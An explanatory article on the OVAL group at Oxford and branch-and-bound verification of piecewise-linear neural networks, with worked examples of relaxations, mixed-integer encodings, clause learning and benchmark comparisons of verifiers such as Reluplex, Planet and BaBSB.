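# Oxford's OVAL group and the branch-and-bound approach to neural network verification

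## What it means to verify a ReLU network, and who the OVAL group are

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range, or finding an input that breaks the rule. It belongs to the older field of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish facts about software and hardware, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) name a 2001 method by Zakrzewski, for networks with a single hidden layer, as the earliest they know of. Methods for less trivial networks appeared only around 2017. That year, a University of Oxford group called OVAL and a colleague at DeepMind began to publish work that treats verification as an optimization problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest value the network's output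 can take and check its sign.

Most of this work concerns networks that classify images. Such a network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Very small changes to the image can change which label it picks. Lu (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks*, reproduces a well-known case in which a classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, then labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence after a noise pattern scaled by 0.005 is added. The two pictures look identical to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a program that searches for one an adversarial attack. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust, but a failed attack is little evidence that it is robust, because the attack may be weak. Lu warns that results from weak attacks can give a false sense of security. Verification is used when attacks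 have failed and someone needs to know whether an adversarial example exists.

### The problem and its canonical form

Verifying a trained network f means proving that its output f(x) has a property P for every input x in a bounded set C. For adversarial robustness, C contains every image in which no pixel differs by more than a fixed amount ε from an original image whose correct label is known. Mathematicians call this set a ball of radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm, although it is a box with one dimension per pixel. The property P is that the correct label scores higher than every other label.

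The choice of C is a simplification. Ideally, C would contain every image that a person would take for the same picture, but as Lu points out, nobody has managed to define that set precisely. A proof for the box doesn't cover a rotated or shifted copy of the image, which usually lies far outside it.

Bunel and colleagues consider only piecewise-linear networks, whose input set can be divided into polyhedra (regions with flat sides) so that the output is a linear function of the input within each one. The divisions usually come from the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which computes max(z, 0) for an input z, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. Fully connected and convolutional layers, which compute weighted sums, preserve piecewise linearity, as does max-pooling, which returns the largest of several numbers. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid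 and tanh are not piecewise linear.

The OVAL papers build the property into the network so that they don't need a separate algorithm for each form of property. Suppose the property is a single inequality, c·f(x) > b, where c·f(x) is a weighted sum of the network's outputs. Adding a layer with weights c and bias −b gives a network with a single output, c·f(x) − b. The property holds exactly when the minimum of this output over C is positive. If the minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

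Properties that join several inequalities need one more step. Take a classifier with three labels, dog, wolf and car, and an image of a dog. Robustness means that dog beats wolf *and* dog beats car, which is the same as requiring the smaller of the two margins to be positive:

min(dog − wolf, dog − car) > 0.

Since min(p, q) = −max(−p, −q), a max-pooling unit between two sign changes computes this minimum. A more lenient property might accept either "dog" or "wolf" and rule out only "car". This is an *or* property, which holds if either dog or wolf scores higher than car. The larger of the two margins must therefore be positive, and a max-pooling unit computes it directly. Stacking such layers can express any combination of *and* and *or* over linear inequalities. Max-pooling units reduce to linear layers and ReLUs, because max(p, q) = q + max(p − q, 0).

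In the resulting canonical form, the network has one output, and the property holds exactly when the smallest possible output is positive. This rewriting does not make any problem easier, as Bunel and colleagues say, but it lets a single procedure handle properties with several *or* clauses, which earlier work had to break into separate queries. When the minimum is positive, its value is also the margin by which the property holds.

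### Complete verifiers and the cost of being exact

Bunel and colleagues classify algorithms by the answers they can give. Attacks, which they call unsound, can disprove some false properties but can never prove a true one. An incomplete verifier proves some true properties and otherwise returns no answer. A complete verifier can prove or disprove every property, given enough time.

The canonical problem can take a long time to solve because ReLUs make it NP-hard, a result that Bunel and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). If the network had no ReLUs, the problem would be a linear program, meaning the minimization of a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and computers routinely solve very large linear programs.

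A short construction shows why. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "p or q or not r", is a standard NP-hard problem. Any such list can be encoded as a network with one input in [0, 1] for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each variable p adds the term max(p, 0) − max(2p − 1, 0) to the output. This term is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between, so it penalizes any value that is neither true nor false. Each clause also adds a term. For "p or q or not r", the term is max(r − p − q, 0), which for true-or-false inputs is zero when the clause holds and 1 when it fails.

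The output of this network is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Proving that the output is always positive therefore means proving that no assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network, or even just on those with one hidden layer, would give a fast method for logical satisfiability, and no such method is known.

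NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the networks people actually train may be easier to verify. The whole OVAL programme depends on that possibility.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The main ideas already appear in a network with one input and two ReLUs. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

a = max(x, 0)  
b = max(x − 0.5, 0)  
y = a − 2b + 0.25.

The property to prove is y > 0, so the network is already in canonical form. We can find the minimum of y directly. For x between −1 and 0, both ReLUs return zero and y = 0.25. Between 0 and 0.5, only a is active, and y = x + 0.25 rises to 0.75. Between 0.5 and 1, both are active, and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) + 0.25 = 1.25 − x falls back to 0.25. The minimum is 0.25, so the property is true.

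This calculation worked because it went through every linear piece, and there were only three. Each ReLU can double the number of pieces, so a network with 300 undecided ReLUs may have up to 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰, combinations to examine. Practical verifiers start by computing a lower bound, a number that the minimum cannot fall below, because this takes less computation than finding the minimum itself. If the lower bound is positive, the property is proved without the exact minimum.

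### Interval arithmetic

The lower bound that takes the least computation comes from interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. If a quantity lies between l and u, multiplying it by a positive weight w gives a range from wl to wu, and a negative weight swaps the two ends. Adding the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives the range of a weighted sum. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

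Besides a bound on the output, the procedure yields a range [l, u] for the input of every hidden ReLU. These ranges are called intermediate bounds. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU always returns zero, and if l ≥ 0, it always passes its input through unchanged. In both cases it is linear over the whole input set and causes no difficulty. If l < 0 < u, the bounds do not show whether it is linear over that set, and the ReLU is called ambiguous.

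In the example, the input of a lies in [−1, 1] and the input of b in [−1.5, 0.5], so both ReLUs are ambiguous. Their outputs lie in [0, 1] and [0, 0.5]. The lowest y compatible with those ranges takes a at its smallest and b at its largest:

0 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.75.

The bound is valid but useless. The network could output −0.75 only if a = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and b = 0.5, which requires x = 1. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each quantity and ignores that a and b depend on the same x.

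### The Planet relaxation

A better bound keeps the dependence on x and gives up something else. Ehlers introduced it in 2017 in a verifier named Planet. The idea is to leave the linear layers exactly as they are and to replace each ambiguous ReLU by linear inequalities that its true behaviour satisfies. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output h, there are three:

h ≥ 0  
h ≥ z  
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

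On a graph of h against z, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z keep h on or above the bent line, and the third keeps it on or below the straight segment joining the two ends. Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. Replacing every ambiguous ReLU with its triangle makes all the constraints linear, so minimizing the output is a linear program.

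For the example, the upper edges of the triangles are a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (x + 1)/4. The output a − 2b + 0.25 is smallest when a is as low as its triangle allows and b as high. That means a = max(x, 0) and b = (x + 1)/4, which gives

y = max(x, 0) − x/2 − 0.25.

This expression has its minimum, −0.25, at x = 0. The Planet bound is thus much better than −0.75 but still fails to prove a true property.

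At x = 0, the linear program has a = 0, which is correct, but b = 0.25, where the real network has b = 0. Because b has a weight of −2 in the output, this error of 0.25 produces the full gap of 0.5 between the bound and the true minimum. The triangle for a adds no error here because a has a positive weight, so minimizing the output pushes a down onto the ReLU's graph. An ambiguous ReLU loosens the bound only when the linear program can reach a lower output by using a point off that ReLU's graph.

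The point x = 0 still gives an upper bound on the minimum, because the minimum over all inputs cannot exceed the output at any one of them. Running the real network on x = 0 gives y = 0.25, so the minimum lies between −0.25 and 0.25. If the output had been negative, x = 0 would have been a counterexample and the search would have ended.

The shape of each triangle depends on l and u, so loose intermediate bounds produce a loose relaxation. In the example the bounds are exact, because the ReLUs come directly after the input and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a weighted sum of inputs over a box. Interval arithmetic loses this exactness in deeper layers, and the errors accumulate. Planet tightens the bounds by working through the network layer by layer. Using the triangles for the earlier layers, it solves linear programs for the lowest and highest input of each ReLU in the next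 layer, then draws that layer's triangles from the results. This requires two linear programs per hidden unit, whereas interval arithmetic needs a few multiplications.

Even with perfect intermediate bounds, the relaxation would usually remain loose, because each triangle is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU and doesn't capture how several ReLUs behave together.

### The exact encoding with binary variables

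One can also write the problem down with no loss at all, if one accepts variables that must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues use an encoding from Tjeng and Tedrake. It gives each ReLU a binary variable δ, equal to 0 when the ReLU returns zero and to 1 when it passes its input through, and imposes four inequalities:

h ≥ 0  
h ≥ z  
h ≤ uδ  
h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces h ≤ 0, hence h = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces h ≤ z, hence h = z. The intermediate bounds also appear here, as the constants that make the other inequality redundant in each case. Unambiguous ReLUs need no binary variable because their state is already known. The verification problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which engineers have spent decades building general-purpose solvers.

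In the example there are two binary variables and four combinations of their values.

| δ for a | δ for b | Inputs x allowed | Output y | Smallest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | x + 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.25 − x | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none | none |

The last combination is impossible because b cannot be active when a is inactive. The other three give the true minimum of 0.25, which proves the property.

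The Planet relaxation is the mixed-integer program without the requirement that δ be 0 or 1. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the limit uδ rises with δ while the limit z − l(1 − δ) falls, so h can be largest where they meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. All the difficulty of exact verification therefore lies in restoring the requirement that δ be 0 or 1. General solvers restore it piece by piece through branch and bound, which splits a problem and bounds the parts. Bunel and colleagues asked how much faster a solver built specifically for neural networks could be.

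### The OVAL group

OVAL stands for Optimization for Vision and Learning. The group is part of Information Engineering in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, and it designs and analyses optimization algorithms for computer vision and machine learning, according to the university's *Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL)* page. M. Pawan Kumar was its principal researcher, according to the speaker's biography for the VMCAI School's 2019 tutorial *Neural Network Verification*. Kumar supervised Lu's doctorate and, with Philip Torr, that of Alessandro De Palma, who wrote *Efficient neural network verification and training* (2023). The group shares its code on GitHub under the name oval-group.

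Torr leads a larger and older group in the same department, the Torr Vision Group, which began at Oxford Brookes University in 2005 and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013. Its doctoral graduates include Kumar, Rudy Bunel and Pushmeet Kohli, who had joined DeepMind by the time OVAL turned to verification. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, opened the series, and Torr and these three former students are four of its five authors. Kohli's involvement gave OVAL a personal link to DeepMind from the start. The link continued through Leonard Berrada, another of Kumar's doctoral students, who went on to DeepMind's robust and verified AI team and lists a 2021 verification paper written there with Bunel, Kumar and others. DeepMind also had its own interest in formal verification, which DeepMind (2019) presented, alongside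 adversarial testing and robust training, as a way to find and remove bugs in learned models.

All of these people worked on other problems before verification. Kohli's doctoral thesis, according to CSaP's *Dr Pushmeet Kohli* profile, dealt with minimizing energy functions by graph cuts, and the publications under MaRDI's *M. Pawan Kumar* entry include an analysis of convex relaxations for discrete labelling problems. An example of such a problem is marking each pixel of an image as foreground or background to minimize the total cost. There are far too many labellings to try them all, so one approach is to let the labels take fractional values, solve the easier convex problem, and study how much accuracy this loses. Replacing a ReLU's binary variable with a triangle is the same technique, which the group had used for years before working on neural networks.

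Its members have since dispersed. De Palma is an assistant professor in data science at the London School of Economics, after research posts at Imperial College London and Inria Paris (LSE, *Dr Alessandro De Palma*). Kohli is Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind (Google Research, *Pushmeet Kohli*). Torr still leads the vision group, which now works on AI safety and AI for science. An undated ELLIS Oxford directory entry, *M. Pawan Kumar*, lists Kumar as an associate professor in the engineering department. Bunel's thesis, *Formal verification of neural networks*, entered Oxford's archive in September 2021, and Lu completed a thesis the following month.

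## The 2018 reinterpretation of earlier verifiers as branch and bound

Reluplex and Planet, two complete verifiers from 2017, grew out of research on logic solvers. Mixed-integer programming comes from operations research, and its users describe the same verification problem in different terms. In a 2018 NeurIPS paper, Bunel and colleagues argued that all three run the same algorithm, branch and bound, and differ only in how they carry out its steps. Land and Doig had published the algorithm for integer programming in 1960. The paper's 2020 journal version extended the argument to two newer verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify.

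### The algorithm step by step

Branch and bound looks for the smallest output of a network in canonical form. It keeps a list of open subproblems, each with a lower bound, and two numbers for the problem as a whole. The global upper bound is the smallest output found so far at an actual input. The global lower bound is a value that no output can fall below. At the start these are +∞ and −∞, and the list holds only the original problem. The algorithm then repeats six steps:

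1. Take a subproblem off the list.
2. Split it into parts that do not overlap and that together cover all of it.
3. For each part, compute an upper and a lower bound on its minimum.
4. If a part's upper bound is below the global one, make it the new global upper bound and discard every open subproblem whose lower bound is higher.
5. Put the part on the list if its lower bound is below the global upper bound. Otherwise discard it, because it can't contain an output smaller than the best one found.
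6. Set the global lower bound to the smallest lower bound on the list, and stop if the two global bounds differ by less than a small tolerance ε.

Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so Bunel and colleagues start the global upper bound at 0. Step 5 then discards every part with a positive lower bound, and any counterexample ends the search. If the list becomes empty, the property holds. This saves a lot of work because the verifier can discard a part whose true minimum is 5 as soon as its lower bound reaches 0.1. The bounding step also becomes a yes-or-no question. The verifier adds the constraint that the output is zero or less and checks whether any point satisfies the relaxed problem. If no point does, the part contains no counterexample.

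The threshold can cause errors in practice. When Bunel and colleagues gave a mixed-integer solver the yes-or-no version of the problem, it stopped at solutions with a value of zero, some of which were not real counterexamples because of the large constants in the encoding. They got correct answers by having the solver minimize the output and stopping it at the first negative value.

Branch and bound leaves open the search order, the branching rule and the bounding method. The search order determines which subproblem the verifier examines next. It matters little when the property is true, because the verifier has to discard every subproblem anyway, but when the property is false, a good order reaches a counterexample sooner. The branching rule determines whether to split on an input or on a ReLU, and which one. For bounding, random sampling of inputs is enough for the upper bound, and a convex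 relaxation usually provides the lower bound.

With ReLU splitting, the search always ends, because each split fixes one ReLU and a subproblem in which every ReLU is fixed is a linear program that can be solved exactly. Input splitting may never reach such a subproblem, because a piece of the input range that contains the bend of a ReLU leaves that ReLU ambiguous however small the piece becomes. The error of the relaxation shrinks with the piece but may not reach zero, so the algorithm needs the tolerance ε.

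### Two splits on the example network

In the example network, y = a − 2b + 0.25, with a = max(x, 0), b = max(x − 0.5, 0) and x between −1 and 1. The Planet relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.25 on y, so a verifier that uses it has to split.

Suppose it splits on b. Where b is inactive, b = 0 and y = a + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. Where b is active, b = x − 0.5 and y = a − 2x + 1.25. The relaxation still requires a ≥ x, so y ≥ 1.25 − x, which is at least 0.25. Both lower bounds are positive, so the list is empty and the property is true.

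Splitting on a does not improve the bound. Where a is inactive, x ≤ 0 and y = 0.25 − 2b. The triangle for b still allows b = (x + 1)/4, which is 0.25 at x = 0, so the bound stays at −0.25. Where a is active, the same triangle gives y ≥ x/2 − 0.25, and the bound is again −0.25. The whole error came from the triangle for b, and the split removed only the triangle for a.

The result changes if the verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds after the split. For x between −1 and 0, the input of b lies in [−1.5, −0.5], so b is always inactive and y = 0.25. For x between 0 and 1, the input of b lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the upper edge of its triangle drops to b ≤ x/2. Then y ≥ x − x + 0.25 = 0.25.

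| Subproblem | Lower bound with the old intermediate bounds | Lower bound after recomputing them |
|---|---|---|
| b inactive | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| b active | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a inactive | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| a active | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A verifier can therefore make up for a poor split with better bounds, but it then has to solve the linear programs for the intermediate bounds again in every subproblem. Bunel and colleagues found that updating the bounds for only some of the layers was sometimes enough.

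Cutting the input range at its midpoint, x = 0, produces the same two halves as splitting on a. The new intermediate bounds take almost no computation, because each half is again a range of inputs and interval arithmetic can start from it. A split on a ReLU deep in a network constrains a hidden value, so it is harder to tighten the bounds of the layers before it.

### Reluplex and Planet

Both tools are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false choices, here the states of the ReLUs, with a separate procedure for arithmetic.

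Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, gives every variable a value from the start and then repairs violated constraints one at a time. It repairs the linear constraints first with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. Then it repairs a ReLU, which may break a linear constraint again. Suppose it looks for y ≤ 0 in the example and starts at x = a = b = 0, where y = 0.25. Raising b to 0.125 lowers y to 0, but the input of b is −0.5, for which a ReLU should return 0. Reluplex could repair this by moving the input of b to 0.125, which means x = 0.625. Now a must be at least 0.625, which raises y to 0.625, so b has to rise again. There is no counterexample, so the repairs could go on forever. To prevent this, Reluplex splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases after repairing it too many times.

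Bunel and colleagues translate this into branch and bound as follows. The repairs are a search for an upper bound below 0, and the count of repairs is the branching rule. The bounding method is a relaxation in which an ambiguous ReLU with input z between l and u and output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0  
h ≥ z  
h ≤ u.

If no point satisfies these and the linear constraints, Reluplex discards the subproblem. As far as Bunel and colleagues could tell, it has no preferred search order.

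Planet assigns states to ReLUs one at a time and checks after each assignment whether the relaxed problem still has a solution. It splits ReLUs in the same way as Reluplex but has no heuristic for choosing among them. It also doesn't look for counterexamples along the way and reports one only when every ReLU has a state.

Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, and the two differ only in the third inequality, which is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) in Planet and h ≤ u in Reluplex. Since z ≤ u, the fraction (z − l)/(u − l) is at most 1, so every point that satisfies Planet's inequality also satisfies Reluplex's. On a graph, Planet's upper limit is the sloping edge of the triangle and Reluplex's is a flat line at height u. The region under the flat line has more than twice the triangle's area.

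In the example, Reluplex's relaxation lets b reach 0.5 at any x. With x = 0 and a = 0, this gives y = −0.75, no better than interval arithmetic, compared with −0.25 for Planet. After a split on a, with all intermediate bounds recomputed, Planet's relaxation gives 0.25 in the half where a is active, while Reluplex's stays at −0.75 and needs a further split on b.

### Mixed-integer solvers, ReluVal and Neurify

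General mixed-integer solvers are the easiest case, because they already use branch and bound and get their bounds from the Planet relaxation. They split a ReLU when they set its binary variable δ to 0 or 1. Their bounds also depend on the encoding. Some earlier work replaced the two separate limits with a single constant M, the larger of −l and u, and Bunel and colleagues describe the result as slightly worse. The bound loosens considerably in the example, where M is 1.5 for b, the upper limit becomes b ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the lower bound on y falls from −0.25 to −0.75.

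ReluVal, by Wang and colleagues, splits on the input dimension that it estimates has the most influence on the output, based on the output's gradient. It computes bounds by symbolic interval propagation, which passes linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of only numerical intervals. This gives a tighter bound for x between 0.5 and 1, where both ReLUs are active. Plain interval arithmetic puts a in [0.5, 1] and b in [0, 0.5], so its lower bound on y is 0.5 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.25. Symbolic propagation keeps a = x and b = x − 0.5, which gives y = 1.25 − x and the exact minimum of 0.25.

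Neurify, a successor to ReluVal by the same authors, uses gradients to choose which ReLU to split and a linear-programming solver to compute the bounds. The table follows Bunel and colleagues' account of all these methods.

| Method | Search order | Branching rule | Source of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | no priority | the ReLU repaired too often | linear program with h ≤ u |
| Planet | no priority | a ReLU, without ranking | linear program with triangles |
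| Mixed-integer solver | the solver's own rules | a binary variable, hence a ReLU | linear program with δ between 0 and 1 |
| ReluVal | no priority | the input with most influence by gradient | symbolic intervals |
| Neurify | no priority | the ReLU with the best gradient score | linear program |

Most of these tools had no particular rule for choosing which subproblem to work on next, whereas Bunel and colleagues' own methods always chose the one with the smallest lower bound.

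### Learning from conflicts

Reluplex and Planet also use conflict analysis, which the six steps leave out. Bunel and colleagues mention in one sentence that both tools use it to find combinations of splits that cannot lead to a counterexample, and then discard further subproblems on that basis. The full technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, is responsible for much of the speed of logic solvers. In branch and bound, subproblems share only the global upper bound, which stays at 0 in a yes-or-no check, so no information passes between them in that case.

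In the example network, suppose a verifier that doesn't recompute intermediate bounds splits on a, takes the half where a is inactive, and splits that half on b. The part with a inactive and b active contains no counterexample, so the verifier records the conflict clause "a is active or b is inactive". The clause is true, but sharing it doesn't help here, because the only half left to search is the one where a is active, and the clause always holds there.

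Now suppose the verifier tries to shorten the clause by dropping the condition on a and bounding the problem with only the condition that b is active. The bound is 0.25, so any counterexample must have b inactive. The same test with b inactive also gives 0.25, so any counterexample must have b active. These two clauses contradict each other, which proves the property without exploring the other half of the poor first split.

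Researchers disagree about how much the 2017 tools gained from clause learning. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex and Planet lost its benefit by handling the ReLU cases inside the arithmetic procedure. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, side with Bunel and colleagues on Planet, crediting it with finding non-trivial conflict clauses, though through repeated calls to a linear-programming solver. The case for Reluplex is weaker, since *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes Reluplex's successor, still lists full clause learning as an ongoing effort.

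Duong and colleagues built their verifier, NeuralSAT, around clause learning. It takes its other parts from branch and bound, choosing which ReLUs to split with a heuristic that OVAL developed and computing bounds by bound propagation. Whenever it fixes a ReLU, it checks whether the stored clauses force the state of others. After a conflict, it can jump back over several splits at once. When it has explored 300 subproblems or run for 50 seconds, it restarts with a different order of splits but keeps the clauses.

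On 60 hard image-classification problems, NeuralSAT proved 20 more properties with restarts than without, a gain of 53%. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding restarts to clause learning and provides little evidence about clause learning alone. Across five benchmark sets, NeuralSAT proved 411 properties and α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that then had no clause learning, proved 452. Duong and colleagues also calculate that a clause involving 16 of a network's 62,464 ReLUs excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of states, but discarding any ordinary subproblem after 16 splits excludes the same number.

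Two projects added clause learning to Marabou itself, which allows a closer comparison. In one case study in *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the modified solver explored 17 states, while Marabou explored 179. It proved 47 more properties than Marabou on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. On handwritten digits, it proved 4 more but found 6 fewer counterexamples. Liu and colleagues explain that their solver stays in a region without counterexamples until it has proved there are none, while Marabou's parallel threads search more widely. They also simplified Marabou's data structures, so clause learning may not account for the whole gain.

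Isac and colleagues derive their clauses from proofs. Each time Marabou finds a subproblem impossible, it can produce a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. The clause can omit any splits that the contradiction doesn't use. Their tool was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a proof-producing Marabou on true properties, and 0.66 to 2.9 times as fast on false ones. NeuralSAT still solved more problems. The pattern in both projects makes sense, since clauses help rule out regions, while a search for a counterexample only needs to find one region that contains one.

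Clause learning has since entered α,β-CROWN too, in the form of linear inequalities. If a subproblem with the ReLUs in a set P active and those in a set N inactive contains no counterexample, then every counterexample satisfies

(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, add these inequalities to the relaxation, where they can raise the bound before the verifier has split any of the ReLUs involved. They point out that an unshortened inequality achieves nothing in the tree it came from, for the reason seen in the example. They therefore drop the splits that contributed least to the bound and check that the proof still works.

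In the example, the long clause becomes the constraint that δ for b is at most δ for a. Adding it to the original problem leaves the lower bound at −0.25. The short clause sets δ for b to 0, which forces b = 0 and raises the bound to 0.25 at once.

Shared clauses also make search order matter for true properties. Zhou and colleagues start with several shallow trees that share clauses, and take subproblems near the top of the tree first because these have few splits and produce short clauses. On one CIFAR image classifier, this raised the share of images proved robust from 47.5% to 54.5%. Attacks show that no verifier could exceed 65%. The gains were smaller on two sets of larger networks, from 119 properties to 125 and from 135 to 140.

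Long clauses can still be useful in a new search tree, which may partly explain why NeuralSAT gains so much from restarts. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse clauses from earlier queries. A combination of ReLU states that is impossible for one set of inputs is also impossible for any subset of it, so a verifier can carry clauses from one query to a narrower one. In Marabou, this made a search for the largest safe perturbation 1.35 times as fast and verification with repeated input splitting 1.92 times as fast.

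Most of this fits the 2018 scheme with one addition, a store of clauses shared by all subproblems. The scheme describes how the early verifiers split, bound and discard subproblems, but not what information they keep. Elsaleh and colleagues write their method as an ordinary branch-and-bound loop that also records a clause when it discards a subproblem and checks new subproblems against the store. Zhou and colleagues treat clauses as part of the bounding method. NeuralSAT's restarts fit less well, because a restart throws away the list of open subproblems and leaves the clauses as the only record of which regions the verifier has ruled out.

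### New methods from old parts

Almost any exact search can be described as branch and bound, so describing earlier verifiers this way is useful only if parts of one can replace parts of another. Bunel and colleagues tested this by building new combinations of these parts.

The first, reluBaB, splits on ReLUs and uses triangles, as Planet does, but recomputes all the intermediate bounds in every subproblem. It clearly outperformed Planet on their deeper networks, and they attribute the gain to the recomputed bounds. The two programs call different linear-programming solvers, which may explain part of the gain, but a separate measurement supports their explanation. As they shrank the input range, rebuilding the relaxation gave much higher lower bounds than keeping the old triangles, especially in deep networks.

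A second method, BaB, keeps the recomputed bounds and splits on inputs, halving the longest side of the input box. That change alone made little difference, but it allowed a third method to use a fast lower bound that Wong and Kolter had devised for training robust networks. Computing this bound takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. The bound suits the subproblems that input splitting produces, because their only constraints are ranges on the inputs.

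The third method, BaBSB, uses this bound for strong branching, which means trying every candidate split before choosing one. For each input dimension i, it cuts the box in half along i and computes fast lower bounds fᵢ₀ and fᵢ₁ for the two halves. It then splits the dimension with the largest min(fᵢ₀, fᵢ₁). The fast bounds are too loose to discard many subproblems but good enough to rank the splits. A linear program then computes the bounds used to discard subproblems. On the collision-avoidance networks, BaBSB matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

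## The first side-by-side comparison of verifiers

Until late 2017, nobody had run the new verifiers on the same problems. Reluplex and Planet each came with its own test set, in a file format that the other tool couldn't read. Bunel and colleagues posted a comparison that November, under a title ending in "a comparative study", and published a revised version at NeurIPS 2018. They also released their code in oval-group's *PLNN verification* repository, which includes scripts that translate between the two formats so that anyone could rerun the experiment.

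### The methods and the rules

Each method had two hours per property, one core of an Intel i7-5930K processor and 20 GB of memory. It got credit for identifying a false property only if it also returned an input that violated the property.

The comparison covered seven methods. Reluplex and Planet ran as their developers had released them. Two baselines used Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. BlackBox passes the network's equations to Gurobi unchanged, and Gurobi computes its own relaxation. MIPplanet uses the encoding with binary variables and takes its intermediate bounds from the Planet relaxation.

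The other three were OVAL's own methods, reluBaB, BaB and BaBSB, which differ only in how they split. The reluBaB method splits the first ambiguous ReLU in the earliest layer that has one. BaB halves the longest side of the input box, and BaBSB uses fast bounds to choose which side to halve.

Adding a second input, w, to the example network shows what BaBSB gains over BaB. This input ranges from −6 to 6 and has no effect on the output. The Planet bound is still −0.25, so a verifier has to split. BaB splits the longest side, so it starts with w, whose side has length 12, rather than x, whose side has length 2. After three rounds of halving, w's side is shorter than x's and there are eight boxes, all with a bound of −0.25. BaB then cuts each box at x = 0, which raises every bound to 0.25 and proves the property. By then it has bounded 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 subproblems.

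BaBSB starts by testing both cuts. Cutting w leaves the fast bound at −0.25 in both halves, while cutting x raises it to 0.25 in both. BaBSB therefore chooses x and finishes after two subproblems.

### The test problems

CollisionDetection, a set of 500 properties from Ehlers, uses a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on given paths will collide. The network has six inputs and two hidden layers, of 40 and 19 units. Ehlers generated the properties by a binary search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same. As the search converges, it produces properties that are only just true or only just false, so the set is a good test of numerical accuracy even though the network is easy to search.

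The 188 ACAS properties come from Katz and colleagues, who released them with Reluplex. They concern networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. It scores five possible manoeuvres, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. Each property describes a scenario and restricts what the network may advise in it. These networks are much deeper than the CollisionDetection one, so interval arithmetic loses more accuracy on them.

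The networks within each set are too alike to allow a controlled study of what makes a property hard to verify. Bunel and colleagues therefore built a third set, PCAMNIST, of 27 networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Each network's input is the image's first k principal components, which are the k combinations of pixels that vary most across the data, so the number of inputs is adjustable. In the standard problem, the network has 10 inputs and 4 layers of 25 hidden units, and the property is true with a margin of 1000. Each of the other problems changes one of these numbers.

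### Results on the two collision sets

Most methods solved all of CollisionDetection within about ten seconds per property, and Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet were extremely fast. The exceptions were reluBaB, which was much slower than the rest, and BlackBox, which returned several invalid counterexamples.

On ACAS, no method gave a wrong answer, but most ran out of time on the hardest properties. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools, solved 149 of the 188 properties (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) in one hour.

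Planet solved none of the false ACAS properties because it has to fix the states of all 300 ReLUs before it can report a counterexample. OVAL's methods, which sample random inputs in each subproblem, solved most of the false properties very quickly but failed to solve a few.

### Why slower bounds won

Bunel and colleagues measured each method's average time per subproblem on 20 of the ACAS properties. Dividing two hours by that average gives a rough idea of how many subproblems each method could process in two hours.

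| Method | Average time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
| BaB | 2.11 s | 3,400 |

BaBSB takes about 1,200 times as long per subproblem as Planet because it solves up to 600 linear programs after every split to recompute the intermediate bounds.

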